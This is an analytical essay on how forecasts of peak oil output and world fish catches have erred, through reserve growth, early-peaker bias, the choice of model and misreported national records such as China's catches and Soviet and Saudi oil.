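The recorded size of an oil field usually increases after its discovery because companies drill at its edges, find more reservoirs and learn to extract a larger share of the oil. Cautious reporting rules also keep the first figures low. Geologists call the increase *reserve growth*. According to the UK Energy Research Centre, in most producing regions it adds more to recorded discoveries than new fields do. Hubbert's calculations from 1967 imply that an American field will eventually yield 5.8 times its first proved estimate, with half of the growth coming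 in the first nine years. Estimates for some American fields still seem to be growing after 70 years.

Reserve growth makes recent discoveries look smaller than they are, because their estimates have had less time to grow than those of older fields. The discovery curve therefore flattens too early, and anyone who extends it will underestimate the total. Forecasters can multiply the recent discoveries by a growth factor taken from older fields, as Hubbert did. But modern seismic surveys measure new fields more accurately from the start, so their estimates may grow less than those of older fields did. On the other hand, a new extraction method can raise estimates again for fields where growth seemed to have ended.

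New areas cause a similar error. In the Paris basin, a creaming curve based on data up to 1986 gave a URR of 15 million tonnes. Explorers then moved into a second group of rocks, and by 1996 the same technique gave 46 million. In the Michigan basin, companies developed the largest group of fields relatively late because they needed better technology to reach it. The rule that large fields come first holds within one kind of rock but can fail for a whole basin or country.

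Hubbert's later work shows the drift as well. In 1967 he plotted American discoveries against the total length of exploratory drilling and obtained a URR of about 170 billion barrels for the lower 48 states. Harris, whose 1977 critique the Centre describes, repeated the procedure on shorter stretches of the same record and found that the estimate rose steadily as he included more drilling. When he fitted the curve by ordinary least squares instead, he got 134 billion barrels, less than companies had already discovered.

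Published URR estimates for conventional oil worldwide had been rising for 50 years by 2009, when they ranged from 2,000 to 4,300 billion barrels. The Centre judged that curve-fitting was more likely to underestimate the stock than to overestimate it, and that this had probably made supply forecasts too pessimistic. It expected the errors to shrink as exploration matured and thought, just before most of the shale boom, that they might already be relatively small for the continental United States.

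Stock estimates can also fall. Hubbert's 1956 curve for American coal was based on a stock of about 1,000 billion short tons. Laherrère cites a German geological survey that put the figure at about 300 billion in 2001, and calculates that the lower figure would bring the American peak forward from 2150 to about 2060. A forecaster therefore cannot correct an unstable estimate simply by adding a margin to it.

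### Forecasts tested against later output

A hold-out test is a more direct check than comparing curves. The tester makes a forecast using only the data available up to some past year, then compares it with what happened next. The oil analyst Richard Nehring did this for two old American basins in a series that began with Oil & Gas Journal's *HUBBERT’S UNRELIABILITY-1* (2006). He applied Hubbert's method as of 1964, 1982 and 2000, reading the URR from the level where the curve of cumulative discoveries flattened out.

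The first basin was California's San Joaquin Valley, which in 1964 looked ideal for the method. Output had peaked in 1945 and begun to decline after 1956, by which time the basin had produced roughly half of its estimated oil. New discoveries had almost stopped. The discovery curve implied a URR of 8 billion barrels, of which explorers had already found 97 percent. For a second estimate, Nehring used Hubbert's growth factors to scale up the more recent discoveries.

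| Data used | Estimated URR (billion barrels) | Forecast output in 2000 (million barrels) | Actual output in 2000 as a multiple of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1964, as recorded | 8.0 | 16 | 13.7 |
| Up to 1964, with growth factors | 9.5 | 41 | 5.3 |
| Up to 1982, with growth factors | 12.1 | 69 | 3.2 |

Actual output in 2000 was 218 million barrels. Production had started rising again in the 1970s and reached a new peak of 272 million in 1985, above the 1945 maximum of 161 million. By the end of 2000 the basin had produced 13 billion barrels, about 60 percent more than the total the 1964 record had implied, and the estimated URR had doubled to about 16 billion.

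The 1964 curve was nearly right about new fields, implying another 255 million barrels of discoveries when explorers found 287 million between 1965 and 2000. Its error came almost entirely from underestimating giant fields discovered by 1911. The estimate for Midway-Sunset, found in 1901, rose from 1.1 billion barrels in 1964 to 3.6 billion in 2000. Nehring puts the oil originally in the ground at 38 to 40 billion barrels or more, so the share that companies expected to recover rose from about a fifth to about two-fifths.

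Hubbert's growth factors could not capture this growth. They were so small for fields older than 30 years that Nehring applied them only to younger ones, and the fields that grew most were already more than 50 years old in 1964. Some of the gap in yearly output may also reflect the decline rates Nehring chose for his forecasts, but the stock estimates, which do not depend on those rates, were also far too low.

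Nehring reports that the method also underestimated recovery in the second basin, the Permian, years before shale drilling transformed the region. The two cases show that a stock estimate can be wrong even with a long record, a clear peak and a nearly flat discovery curve. They don't establish how often the method fails, because there are only two and a critic chose them.

For the former Soviet Union, Laherrère found that data up to 1980 would have given a peak in 1988 and a URR of 200 billion barrels. With data up to 1997, he lowered the URR to 170 billion and expected output to keep declining. He trusted the curve enough to cut the official discovery total from 290 billion barrels to 190 billion to match the timing of the peak. By 2005, however, he was using a URR of 250 billion.

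He did better with the United Kingdom. British discoveries had come in two waves, which peaked in 1974 and 1984, and he found that production followed about 11 years later. From this he concluded in 2000 that output was close to its second peak, at about 2.8 million barrels a day, and would be declining by 2001. By 2005 it had fallen to around 2 million. His stock estimate was also steady. Companies had found 31 billion barrels by the time of the first article, and the second used a URR of 30 to 33 billion.

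This was a short-range forecast, and it used discovery records for individual fields as well as production figures. Britain publishes estimates of proved and probable reserves for each field, which few countries do. Its fields were much younger than those of the San Joaquin Valley, and companies had developed them with modern equipment, which may have left less room for late growth. Even so, Laherrère was too pessimistic about the decline. In 2000 he expected the second wave of fields to be approaching exhaustion by 2010, but in 2005 he forecast that Britain would still be producing a million barrels a day around 2012.

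## Adding regions into a world forecast

Forecasters can model each producing region separately and add up the results, without assuming that world output follows a regular curve. But the total includes regions that have barely started producing, and forecasters know most about regions that started early and have already peaked. They therefore need the fourth premise, that the regions they have observed are representative of the rest.

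### The sum of many bell curves

Suppose that every region holds the same amount of oil and that its output follows a Gaussian bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 years. Peak dates vary between regions, following a normal distribution with a mean of 2010 and a standard deviation of 20 years. When one adds up a large number of such curves, the variances add, so world output follows another bell curve. It peaks in 2010 and has a standard deviation of

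√(15² + 20²) = 25 years

The total amount of oil doesn't depend on when the regions peak, so a wider curve must also be lower. World output peaks at 15/25, or 60 percent, of the sum of the regional peaks, so adding up every region's record output would overestimate the world's maximum by two-thirds.

World output also declines more slowly than a typical region's. A region's output falls by 20 percent in the ten years after its peak, while world output falls by only 8 percent in the ten years after the world peak. The decline in a few depleted countries is therefore a poor guide to how fast world output will fall.

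### Early-peaker bias

Now suppose that a forecaster in 1990 can use only the regions that have already peaked. These are about 16 percent of the total, and their mean peak date is

2010 − 20 × φ(1)/Φ(−1) = 2010 − 30.5 = 1979.5

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. The estimate is some 30 years too early. In 1980 the world would have been producing just under half of its eventual maximum. This error is *early-peaker bias*. A larger sample doesn't remove it, because every region in the sample is there for having peaked early.

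Waiting reduces the bias only slowly:

| Year of the forecast | Share of regions past their peak | Their mean peak date | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 16% | 1979 or 1980 | 30 |
| 2000 | 31% | 1987 | 23 |
| 2010 | 50% | 1994 | 16 |
| 2030 | 84% | 2004 | 6 |

Weighting the regions by size makes no difference on average if size is unrelated to peak date, but for oil the two seem to be related. Dittmar's *Regional Oil Extraction and Consumption* (2016) gives figures for conventional oil, defined as crude and condensate without North American shale oil and tar sands. Between 2005 and 2014, output fell from 5.1 to 2.8 million barrels a day in the European members of the OECD and rose from 22.4 to 25 million in the Middle Eastern members of OPEC, which by 2014 produced about nine times as much as the European group.

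Suppose that regions hold twice as much oil for every 20 years later they peak. The world peak then moves later by 20 × ln 2, or about 14 years, to 2024. But the size-weighted mean peak year for regions that had peaked by 1990 moves only to about 1982, so the error grows to 42 years. If regions instead held half as much oil for every 20 years later they peaked, the world would peak in 1996 and the error would shrink to 20 years. Weighting by size cannot correct for large, late-peaking regions that are missing from the sample.

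Nobody in 1990 would have said that the world had peaked in 1980, because output was visibly still growing. In practice, forecasters who reason from regions that peaked early conclude that the world peak is imminent or has only just passed. Nature Asia's *Peak oil draws near* quotes George Jankauskas, an engineer at the oil company RWE Dea, who thought that Iraq was probably the only country still to peak and that the world had peaked about five years earlier. But by Dittmar's figures, Russia and China both produced more in 2014 than in 2005, even counting only conventional oil.

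Reynolds (2014), in *World oil production trend*, made the same kind of comparison more formally. He indexed world output against the earlier records of the United States and the former Soviet Union to gauge what might come next. Both had peaked long before the world, and output in both later recovered strongly.

A forecast can also be roughly right about the regions it covers and still be wrong about the world. Laherrère (1999), in *World oil supply*, set aside Saudi Arabia, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi because they were not pumping at full capacity. For the rest of the world, he shifted the curve of past discoveries forward by 15 years, found that it closely matched production, and concluded that output there was about to peak. He also expected world output to peak within the decade and then decline. Dittmar's figures imply that conventional output outside the Middle Eastern OPEC countries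 fell from 49.8 million barrels a day in 2005 to 46 million in 2014. But growth in the Middle East made up for about two-thirds of that fall, and world conventional output stayed almost flat.

### Forecasts built country by country

A forecast that models every country includes those that peak late, but the forecaster still has to assume how much oil they hold. That amount is hard to estimate from a production record that is still rising.

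Four forecasts of this kind are old enough to check against what happened. Laherrère and Colin Campbell, another former oil-company explorer, published one in 1998. In *Forecasting the limits to the availability and diversity of global conventional oil* (2014), Hallock, Wu and colleagues revisited a model that Hallock, Hall and others had built in 2002 and published in 2004. Australia's Bureau of Infrastructure, Transport and Regional Economics (BITRE) published another forecast in *Transport energy futures* (2009). The fourth, by Nashawi and colleagues, is described in a press summary, *World crude oil production may peak a decade earlier than some predict* (2010).

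| Forecast | Coverage | Assumed total stock (billion barrels) | Forecast peak | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and Laherrère, 1998 | Nearly all producing countries | 1,800, conventional | About 2005, at 71 million barrels a day | Conventional output flat at about 72 million until 2014 |
| Hallock, Hall and colleagues, 2004 | 46 nations | 1,900, 2,900 or 3,900, conventional | Between 2004 and 2053, depending on the scenario | A high in 2005 on a narrow definition of conventional oil |
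| BITRE, 2009 | About 40 countries and regions | Extrapolated from discoveries in each region | A plateau for all crude from 2006 to 2016, then decline | A new high in November 2018 |
| Nashawi and colleagues, 2010 | 47 countries | 2,140, crude | 2014, at 79 million barrels a day | All crude at 83 million in May 2025 |

#### Campbell and Laherrère

Campbell and Laherrère used field data from the firm Petroconsultants. Laherrère modelled almost every country with up to four Hubbert curves and matched each peak in production to an earlier peak in discoveries. He put the total stock of conventional oil at 1,800 billion barrels, of which the world had produced about 800 billion.

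According to Dittmar, Campbell and Laherrère expected output to decline by 2 to 3 percent a year after 2005, to about 60 million barrels a day by 2015. The peak they forecast was close to actual output in 2005, but the decline did not follow. If the world produced about 25 billion barrels of conventional oil a year from 1998 on, it had used roughly two-thirds of the assumed stock by the end of 2014, yet output had barely fallen. Either the assumed stock was too small or output could hold up well past the halfway point. Dittmar still credits them with foreseeing the end of oil below 30 dollars a barrel and the steep decline in Western Europe.

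Dittmar also scored later forecasts region by region. The International Energy Agency (IEA) based its forecasts on expected demand, while the Association for the Study of Peak Oil (ASPO) based its forecasts on estimates of the oil stock. The table compares their forecasts for 2015 with conventional output in 2014, in millions of barrels a day. The figures for the rest of the world are calculated by subtraction.

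| Region | ASPO, 2001 | ASPO, 2006 | IEA, 2001 | IEA, 2006 | Output in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Europe | 2.8 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Russia | 5.5 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| China | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Middle Eastern OPEC | 23.3 | 19.0 | 37.0 | 25.7 | 25.0 |
| Rest of the world | 27.9 | 35.7 | 34.2 | 37.1 | 28.9 |
| World | 61.5 | 66.0 | 86.0 | 80.0 | 71.0 |

ASPO was most accurate for Europe, where output was already falling and continued to fall. Its largest percentage error was for China, where it expected about half of the actual output. In Russia, output had collapsed after the Soviet peak, and ASPO treated a later recovery as temporary. Laherrère had been more pessimistic in 1999, expecting the former Soviet Union's output to decline by about 10 percent a year.

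The forecasts from 2006 also show why a good world total can be misleading. The IEA was closer than ASPO in all four named regions, yet ASPO was closer for the world. ASPO had underestimated the four regions by almost 12 million barrels a day and overestimated the rest by nearly 7 million, so much of its error cancelled out. (The subtraction is rough, because ASPO may have left out some deep-water and polar oil that Dittmar counts.)

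Forecasters who add regions together hope that the regional errors will cancel. If 46 equal regions have independent errors of 30 percent each, the typical error in the total is 30/√46, or about 4 percent. But errors with a common cause do not shrink in this way. With a correlation of 0.25 between regions, the error in the total is about 15 percent, and adding more regions hardly reduces it. A new drilling technique or a habit of underestimating stocks could produce such a correlation.

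#### The 46-nation model

The model that Hallock, Hall and their colleagues published in 2004 covered 99 percent of the world's crude output in 2001. In the model, each nation's output grows to meet demand until the nation has produced 50 or 60 percent of its stock. Output then declines at a rate equal to yearly output at the peak divided by the oil remaining. The researchers created 36 scenarios by combining these two turning points with three stock estimates, two rates of growth in demand (about 1.5 and 3 percent a year) and three limits on how fast a nation could raise output (5, 7.5 and 15 percent a year).

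The stock estimate had the largest effect on the date of the world peak. No other setting moved that date by more than ten years, and peaks after 2037 occurred only with the largest stock.

Hallock and colleagues then compared the scenarios with actual output from 2002 to 2012. Their narrower definition of conventional oil excludes very heavy oil, remote polar oil except Alaska's, and oil from water more than 500 metres deep. By this definition, output peaked in 2005 at 24.4 billion barrels a year. The best scenario had the smallest stock, peaked in 2004 at 23.9 billion, and was within 1 percent of actual output in 2012. The best scenario with the middle stock was 20 percent too high that year. The smallest stock also gave the closest match in 30 of the 46 countries, which supplied 77 percent of output in 2008. The best scenario still overestimated output in some countries and underestimated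 it in others, but these errors roughly cancelled out.

They concluded that the data had largely settled the debate about how much conventional oil the world could practically produce. This claim is too strong, because they chose the best of 36 scenarios after the fact and had revised the starting figures, raising world output in 2001 by 5.7 percent. Assuming a small stock also did not guarantee a good forecast. The 12 scenarios that did so missed output in 2012 by 0.1 to 9.3 billion barrels a year, and three of them did worse than the best scenario with the middle stock. The test therefore also partly tested the assumed growth limit and turning point.

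Slow growth could also mean that companies and governments were developing a larger stock slowly. Hallock and colleagues considered this extremely unlikely, because the price of oil had more than tripled. But they accepted that political instability could hold back investment, and that companies might prefer shale or deep water to conventional oil in risky places.

Their forecast for the years after 2012 is a harder test. It uses a wider definition of conventional oil, which includes deep-water and polar oil but leaves out shale, tar sands and Venezuela's extra-heavy oil. Output on this definition was about 70 million barrels a day in 2012. In their optimised scenario, with each nation's settings adjusted to fit the record, output falls to 11 million below that level by 2020 and 27 million below it by 2030. A straight line between those dates gives about 51 million for 2025.

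Peak Oil Barrel's *May World and Non-OPEC Oil Production* (2025) puts world output of crude and condensate at 83.3 million barrels a day in May 2025, or 69.9 million without the United States. Subtracting another 5 million for Canadian tar sands (the top of the range that Hallock and colleagues expected by 2035) and 1 million for Venezuelan extra-heavy oil leaves about 64 million. The model had closely matched eleven years of data, but thirteen years later this total is 13 million above its forecast, even though the total excludes all of America's conventional oil as well as its shale.

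#### The Australian forecast

BITRE started with each region's discovery record, adjusted it, usually upwards, to match the stock estimated from production, and extrapolated it into the future. It then used the past delay between finding oil and producing it to turn the discovery curve into a production curve. The upward adjustment made its forecasts more optimistic than those of most peak-oil analysts, although much of the discovery data came from Campbell and Laherrère.

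BITRE concluded that conventional oil from land and shallow water was just past its peak. It expected deep-water and non-conventional oil to turn this slight decline into a gently rising plateau for total crude, until a long decline began with what it called "the 2017 drop-off". The forecast assumed that weak economic growth would not reduce demand; BITRE thought a long slump would probably delay the drop-off. More output from the Middle East would also delay it, but would make the later fall steeper.

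Output did not begin a lasting decline in 2017. According to Peak Oil Barrel, it reached a high in November 2018, and in 2025 the site projected that output would exceed that level in November 2025.

BITRE correctly predicted that European output would keep declining and that North American output would rebound. But it underestimated the rebound because it expected the growth to come from Canadian heavy oil and deep water in the Gulf of Mexico. Its chart shows North American output staying below 4.5 billion barrels a year throughout the century, whereas the United States alone produced about 5 billion in 2025, mostly thanks to shale.

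#### Adding more cycles

Nashawi and colleagues tried to handle irregular national records by fitting a separate Hubbert curve to each visible rise and fall in output. Changes in technology, politics and regulation often cause these cycles, so a multi-cycle model describes the past far better than a single curve. By 2010 they could compare their forecasts with output from 2006 to 2008, and the fit was good.

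Their forecast peak of 79 million barrels a day in 2014 was either too high or too low, depending on which oil it covers. The press summary describes it as a forecast for conventional crude, for which the actual figure was about 71 million by Dittmar's count. Hallock and colleagues list it as a forecast for all crude, and output of all crude in May 2025 was about 6 percent above the forecast peak.

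The greater weakness is that a forecaster can only fit cycles that have already begun. A 47-country model from 2010 could not fit the American shale cycle, which had barely started. Laherrère recognised the problem in 1999, when he modelled American drilling with four cycles and then asked whether there would be another.

Hallock and colleagues considered shale, but their treatment shows how easily a model built for old fields can miss a new production cycle. They took the more optimistic estimate of about 20 billion barrels for the Bakken formation in North Dakota, assumed that companies would produce it like conventional oil, and found that it would delay the world peak by about six months. The calculation was reasonable for one formation with a fixed stock, but several formations contributed to the shale boom.

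#### Borrowing the decline from early peakers

Dittmar criticized earlier forecasts for using unreliable reserve figures, so he built a model from production records alone. He noticed that production in Western Europe, Mexico and Indonesia had declined in similar ways, and he assumed that every ageing region would follow the same pattern. Output would hold steady for a few years, fall by 3 percent a year for five years, and then fall by 6 percent a year. He expected this process to begin between 2015 and 2020 in every region outside the Middle Eastern OPEC countries.

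Dittmar's decline curve has another form of early-peaker bias. He took the speed of decline, but not the date of the world peak, from the three regions, which he chose because they were already declining. The curve therefore left out regions whose output had levelled off without falling, or had fallen and then recovered.

In *A Regional Oil Extraction and Consumption Model. Part II* (2017), Dittmar used the results to predict a supply crisis beginning as early as 2020. He expected oil use per person to fall by about 5 percent a year in most Western European countries and by 2 to 3 percent a year in other importing regions. World oil use instead rose from about 93 or 94 million barrels a day in 2015 to 103 or 104 million in late 2025, according to IEA figures in DW's *Peak oil* (2025). S&P Global's *OPEC hikes 2050 oil demand forecast again* (2026) gives OPEC's figure for 2025 as 105.1 million.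 These totals rule out a general supply crisis of the kind Dittmar described, but they don't show that conventional output rose, because they include gas liquids and other fuels.

The fall in output in 2026 doesn't show that any of these forecasts was right, because a war caused it and none of the models included such a war.

### Forecasts from individual fields

A forecaster can also divide the total much more finely. Fiévet, Forró and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting future oil production in Norway and the UK*, modelled each oil field in the two countries. A field's output usually rises quickly, stays near its peak for a while and then declines slowly. They ignored the rise and fitted the decline with a stretched exponential:

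f(t) = f0 exp(−(t/τ)^β)

Here f0 is output at the start of the decline, τ sets its time scale and β sets its shape. If β is below 1, the percentage decline slows over time, which gives the field a long tail. For Norway's Oseberg field, β was 0.66.

Fiévet and colleagues then tested how well each field's curve would have predicted its past output. For every month since the decline began, they fitted the curve to the earlier data and compared its forecast with later output. If the curve had overestimated output by 10 percent on average, they lowered the new forecast by 10 percent.

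Forecasts for single fields could still be poor. The curve for Oseberg overestimated future output by as much as 70 percent in 1999 and underestimated it by the same amount in 2002. Forecasts of national totals were much better, because errors in different fields mostly cancelled out. The method assumes that these errors are independent, and Fiévet and colleagues found no significant sign that the fields responded to demand together.

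To allow for new fields, they also divided fields into those that had produced more than 50 million barrels and those that had produced less, estimated how many of each remained, and simulated their dates, sizes and output a thousand times. The estimates suggested that Norway had about four more large fields to come and Britain about one. The number of small fields was much less certain, although they thought fields below about 10 million barrels would lose money unless the oil price rose well above $100 a barrel.

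For a hold-out test, they used data up to 2008 to forecast the following six years and compared the result with a curve fitted to each country's total output.

| | Norway | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the curve fitted to national output, 2008 to 2014 | 19% too low | 16% too low |
| Error of the field-level forecast, 2008 to 2014 | 2% too low | 5% too low |
| Change in the national curve's forecast for 2014 to 2030 after six more years of data | 5.2 times as high | 2.4 times as high |
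| Change in the field-level forecast for the same years | 10% higher | 8% higher |

The last two rows are the stronger evidence for the method. A forecaster using the national curve would have had to raise the forecast for Norway more than fivefold after six years, even though Norway was well past its peak and published excellent data. The national curve fell too fast because it left out the long tails of production from old fields and the output of small new ones. The field-level model could include them because it did not require the country's decline to follow one smooth curve.

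The advantage is clear for old fields, but the test could only start in 2008 because too many of the large fields had not been declining for long enough before then. Fields that were still growing or on a plateau had no decline to fit, so Fiévet and colleagues treated them as undiscovered. In a region where most fields are like this, nearly the whole forecast would come from simulated discoveries.

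The 2014 forecast of European imports implies that Norwegian output would fall from 1.45 million barrels a day in 2014 to about 1.0 million in 2020 and 0.7 million in 2025. Output was instead above its 2014 level in the early 2020s, mainly because Johan Sverdrup, a giant field found in 2010, began production in 2019. The simulations allowed for a few more large fields, but averaging a thousand simulations spreads the effect of any one giant field over many possible dates and sizes. Britain had no comparable new field, and its output continued to decline.

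Field-level detail also doesn't help forecasters anticipate a new way of extracting oil. A decline curve fitted in 1964 would have missed the later growth in output from the San Joaquin Valley's oldest fields. Before the shale boom, forecasters had hardly any shale wells from which to extrapolate a decline. Forecasting thousands of US fields separately would have improved the forecast for those fields but left out the ones that later supplied most of the growth.

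Fiévet and colleagues suggest extending their method to other countries and eventually to the world. But the method needs a production history for every field, and they say earlier forecasters worked with national totals because such data were lacking.

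## Forecasts from incomplete or false records

Every forecast described so far relied on records of past output, discoveries or reserves, some of which are incomplete or false. A constant error has little effect on the estimated peak year, but an error that grows or shrinks over time can create a false peak or hide a real one.

### Three faults in a record

Suppose records capture a share c of true output. Recorded output then grows at roughly the growth rate of true output plus the growth rate of c. Records that always capture 60 percent understate output but still show the correct peak year. If the captured share rises from 60 to 70 percent over ten years, recorded growth is about 1.5 percentage points a year too high, and a true decline of 1 percent a year looks like a slow rise.

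Figures are *missing at random* if the chance of losing one doesn't depend on the producer, the amount or the year. The recorded share of production then varies around a constant, so the trend is right on average but can be noisy. If 100 equal producers each have an 80 percent chance of reporting, the typical error in the scaled-up total is about 5 percent. But if one producer supplies a fifth of the total, one missing return from it makes that year's figure much too low.

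Producers may also hide their figures, perhaps to evade a quota or to withhold information from a rival, as AI companies may do by not disclosing training runs. These motives change over time, and so does the hidden share. If the producers that hide their figures are the ones still growing, the remaining records also have early-peaker bias.

In *misreporting*, a producer publishes a false figure and gains by it. If everyone exaggerated by a fixed 20 percent, the peak year would still be correct. But an official who must report 5 percent growth every year from a fishery that has stopped growing has to exaggerate by 5 percent after one year and by 63 percent after ten.

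Better record-keeping can also distort a trend, even when nobody has a motive to deceive. Zeller and Pauly (2018), in *The 'presentist bias' in time-series data*, describe this happening when a country begins to count a fishery it had ignored. Recorded catches rise, but nobody corrects the figures for earlier years, so the record shows growth that never took place.

### Chinese catches and the world total

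The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) compiles the world's fishery statistics, mostly from national reports. China's reported marine catch rose from 3.9 million tonnes in 1985 to about 10.3 million in 1995. Watson, Pang and Pauly (2001) argued in *The Marine Fisheries of China* that local officials had invented much of this growth.

They first argued that the officials who collected the figures had an incentive to overstate output, because reporting higher output won them promotion. In 1997 a nationwide check across all sectors found 60,000 violations of China's statistics law, and 57 percent of them involved misreporting or tampering. The economist Robert Dernberger, whom they quote, pointed out that local units with the same incentives will make errors in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel when the provinces are added up.

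Chinese officials disagreed about whether there was a motive to exaggerate catches. Associated Press (2001) reported that one official thought fishing was too small a part of the economy for anyone to bother exaggerating. A month earlier, a spokesman for his ministry had said that until two years before, local officials had earned promotions through larger catches.

The reported catches also looked biologically implausible. A 1983 study of the large yellow croaker in the East China Sea found that fishing had already greatly reduced the stock, and that more fishing would reduce the catch. Fishing increased, yet the reported catch recovered in the mid-1980s and then climbed steadily.

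#### Estimating the catch from the sea itself

To estimate how far off the reports were, Watson divided the oceans into cells half a degree across. He assigned each reported catch to the cells in its reported statistical area where the species lives and the country could fish. He then fitted a model that predicted the catch per square kilometre from water depth and primary production (the growth of plankton and other organisms at the base of the food web).

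Reported catches along much of the Chinese coast exceeded 10 tonnes per square kilometre a year, while the model predicted 2 to 5. Only 0.3 percent of the world's ocean area had reported catches above 10 tonnes, and nearly a third of that area was in Chinese waters. Most of the other areas with such high catches had exceptional primary production, as off Peru, where currents bring nutrients up from deep water.

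This model cut the average Chinese catch of the 1990s by 64 percent. However, Watson scaled its predictions to match the reported world total, so it could show that China's figures were disproportionately high but not that the world total was too high. He and Pauly later published an expanded model in *Nature*. According to The Irish Times' *Something fishy about the figures*, that model estimated China's 1999 catch at 5.5 million tonnes instead of the reported 10.1 million, a cut of 46 percent. The two percentages cover different years, but the gap between them suggests that the size of the exaggeration was much less certain than its existence.

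With the model's estimates in place of the official ones, the world catch had been falling by 350,000 tonnes a year since 1988. The fall was 660,000 tonnes a year without the Peruvian anchoveta, a small fish whose numbers fluctuate wildly.

#### FAO's reply

FAO's fisheries department replied in *Fishery Statistics* that it had known about the problem for years and was already working on it with China. It also called the removal of anchoveta arbitrary, since nobody doubted that those fish had been caught. That is a fair objection to claims about the total catch, but excluding anchoveta can help in assessing whether other fisheries are declining. FAO had done a similar analysis that excluded anchoveta and four other fluctuating species.

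FAO's figures without China show a smaller decline than the model does. Outside China, the total catch of marine fish for food had been stable since the mid-1980s. The catch per person fell from 11.8 kilograms in 1986 to 9.3 in 1999, but the population grew by 23 percent, which implies that the total fell by only about 3 percent. With China included, the total rose slightly. China's reports therefore accounted for the apparent growth, but the conclusion that the world catch was falling, rather than level, depended on the model.

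FAO added that it based its warnings about overfishing mainly on direct assessments of fish stocks. Those assessments would remain valid whatever China had caught, which is a good reason not to use catch totals as the only evidence of depletion.

#### Official and reconstructed catches today

China's government responded to the implausible growth by announcing a zero-growth policy in 1998, and reported catches promptly stopped growing. Pauly and Froese (2011), in *Comments on FAO's State of Fisheries and Aquaculture, or 'SOFIA 2010'*, regard the flat figures as no more reliable than the rising ones. In 2008 China cut its figures for 2006 by about 13 percent after an agricultural census, which lowered the world total by about 2 percent, according to Our World in Data's *Capture fishery production* (2026). FAO then revised the Chinese figures for years back to 1997, but the suspicious growth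 had begun more than ten years earlier. Pauly and Froese wanted China to sample landings at its ports, as India had done with FAO's help in the 1950s.

China has also been accused of reporting too little. Its distant-water fleets reported an average catch of 368,000 tonnes a year from 2000 to 2011, but VOA reported that Pauly and others had estimated 4.6 million. FAO thought this estimate was too high. If it were right, the missing 4.2 million tonnes would nearly offset the 4.6 million by which, according to the Nature model, China overstated its 1999 catch. The world total could then be about right even though the figures for both Chinese fleets were badly wrong.

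Pauly's Sea Around Us project has since reconstructed catches country by country, adding estimates of unreported fishing and of fish thrown back dead. It puts the peak world marine catch at 130 million tonnes in 1996. FAO's figures also peak in 1996, but at 86 million, partly because they exclude discarded fish. FAO's figures fell to about 77 million by 2010, recovered to 84.5 million in 2018, helped by large anchoveta catches, and dropped to 78.8 million in 2020, according to its *Capture fisheries production*. The marine catch in 2024 was about 80 million tonnes, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Aquaculture production passes 100 million tonnes for first time says FAO*.

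The reconstructed catch has declined by about 1.2 million tonnes a year since 1996, according to Saving Seafood (2018). Zeller and Pauly attribute the steadier official record to better counting of recent catches. Their explanation is plausible, but the same research group produced both the reconstruction and the 2001 model, so the two are not independent evidence.

### The CIA and Soviet oil

The Soviet government published its oil output but kept its reserves secret, so outsiders had to infer how long output could grow. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) paper *A Discussion Paper on Soviet Petroleum Production* (1977) concluded that output would soon peak. In a later paper answering its critics, the CIA (1977) repeated that output would not stay at its maximum for long and would then fall sharply.

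The CIA explained its reasoning in its comments on a critique by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Older fields in the western regions were declining faster than Soviet planners had expected, so West Siberia had to replace their lost output as well as provide growth. If West Siberia had only met its original plan, the Soviet Union would have produced 8.94 million barrels a day in 1975 instead of 9.82 million. Samotlor, the region's giant field, was due to reach its planned peak in 1977 or 1978, after which all growth would have to come from smaller fields.

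"Soon" is hard to test, but the CIA also predicted that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe would need to import at least 3.5 million barrels of oil a day by 1985, and perhaps 4.5 million. According to *Soviet oil situation*, an evaluation for the Senate Intelligence Committee, the analysts later said they would rewrite that sentence because they had meant to describe what would happen if the Soviet Union did not change the way it used energy.

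Output instead kept rising for another decade. Oil & Gas Journal's *Soviet Oil Industry Woes May Extend Crisis* gives a peak of 12.48 million barrels a day of crude and condensate in 1987, 27 percent above the 1975 level. Soviet oil consumption had peaked at 9.1 million barrels a day in 1982 and was 8.9 million in 1987, which left about 3.6 million to export, some of it to Eastern Europe. Excluding gas liquids, output was 11.7 million barrels a day in both 1987 and 1988, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Production Rise, Consumption Fall May Turn Soviet Oil Exports Higher*.

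When output was about 11.6 million barrels a day, *Russian roulette*, an article on Soviet depletion, treated that year's official figures as support for the CIA's forecast, which seemed for a while to be coming true. Output then rose by nearly another 8 percent.

The CIA had good information about the old fields, but it could not tell how much the smaller ones would yield or how hard the government would work to develop them. Secrecy about reserves explains part of this error. The rest came from assuming that the government would not change its plans in response to the decline. Output fell steeply after 1987, but the Soviet economy was collapsing at the time, and Russia's later recovery suggests that depletion was not the main cause.

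### Simmons and Saudi Arabia

Matthew Simmons, who ran an investment bank for the energy industry, had even less official data to work with. OPEC countries once published output for each field but later stopped, according to Resilience's *Twilight in the Desert by Matt Simmons*. Slides from Simmons & Company International show that Saudi Arabia's reported reserves rose from 170 billion barrels in 1987 to 255 billion in 1988. The reported figure then stayed between 260 and 263 billion from 1989 to 2003, although the country produced oil throughout.

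Simmons therefore turned to more than 200 Society of Petroleum Engineers papers in which engineers described water, pressure and rock problems in the largest Saudi fields, including Ghawar, the world's largest oil field. He also used a 1979 US Senate staff report, in which the staff considered 9.8 million barrels a day a more realistic goal than the 12 million that the operating company, Aramco, claimed.

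In his 2005 book *Twilight in the Desert*, Simmons concluded that Saudi output was close to its peak and might soon fall sharply. He also thought the country would probably never supply as much as the major forecasts expected, a claim quoted in Mother Jones' *Matt Simmons' Bombshell*. He later told Petroleum News that technical readers had persuaded him that output had already passed its sustainable peak.

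Saudi crude output rose from roughly 9.5 million barrels a day in 2005 to roughly 10.5 million in both 2016 and 2022, so the predicted decline did not occur. Simmons was more accurate about the major forecasts. Output from the Middle Eastern members of OPEC fell about a third short of the International Energy Agency's 2001 forecast. However, OPEC limits its output to support prices, so this shortfall is weak evidence that the fields could not have produced more.

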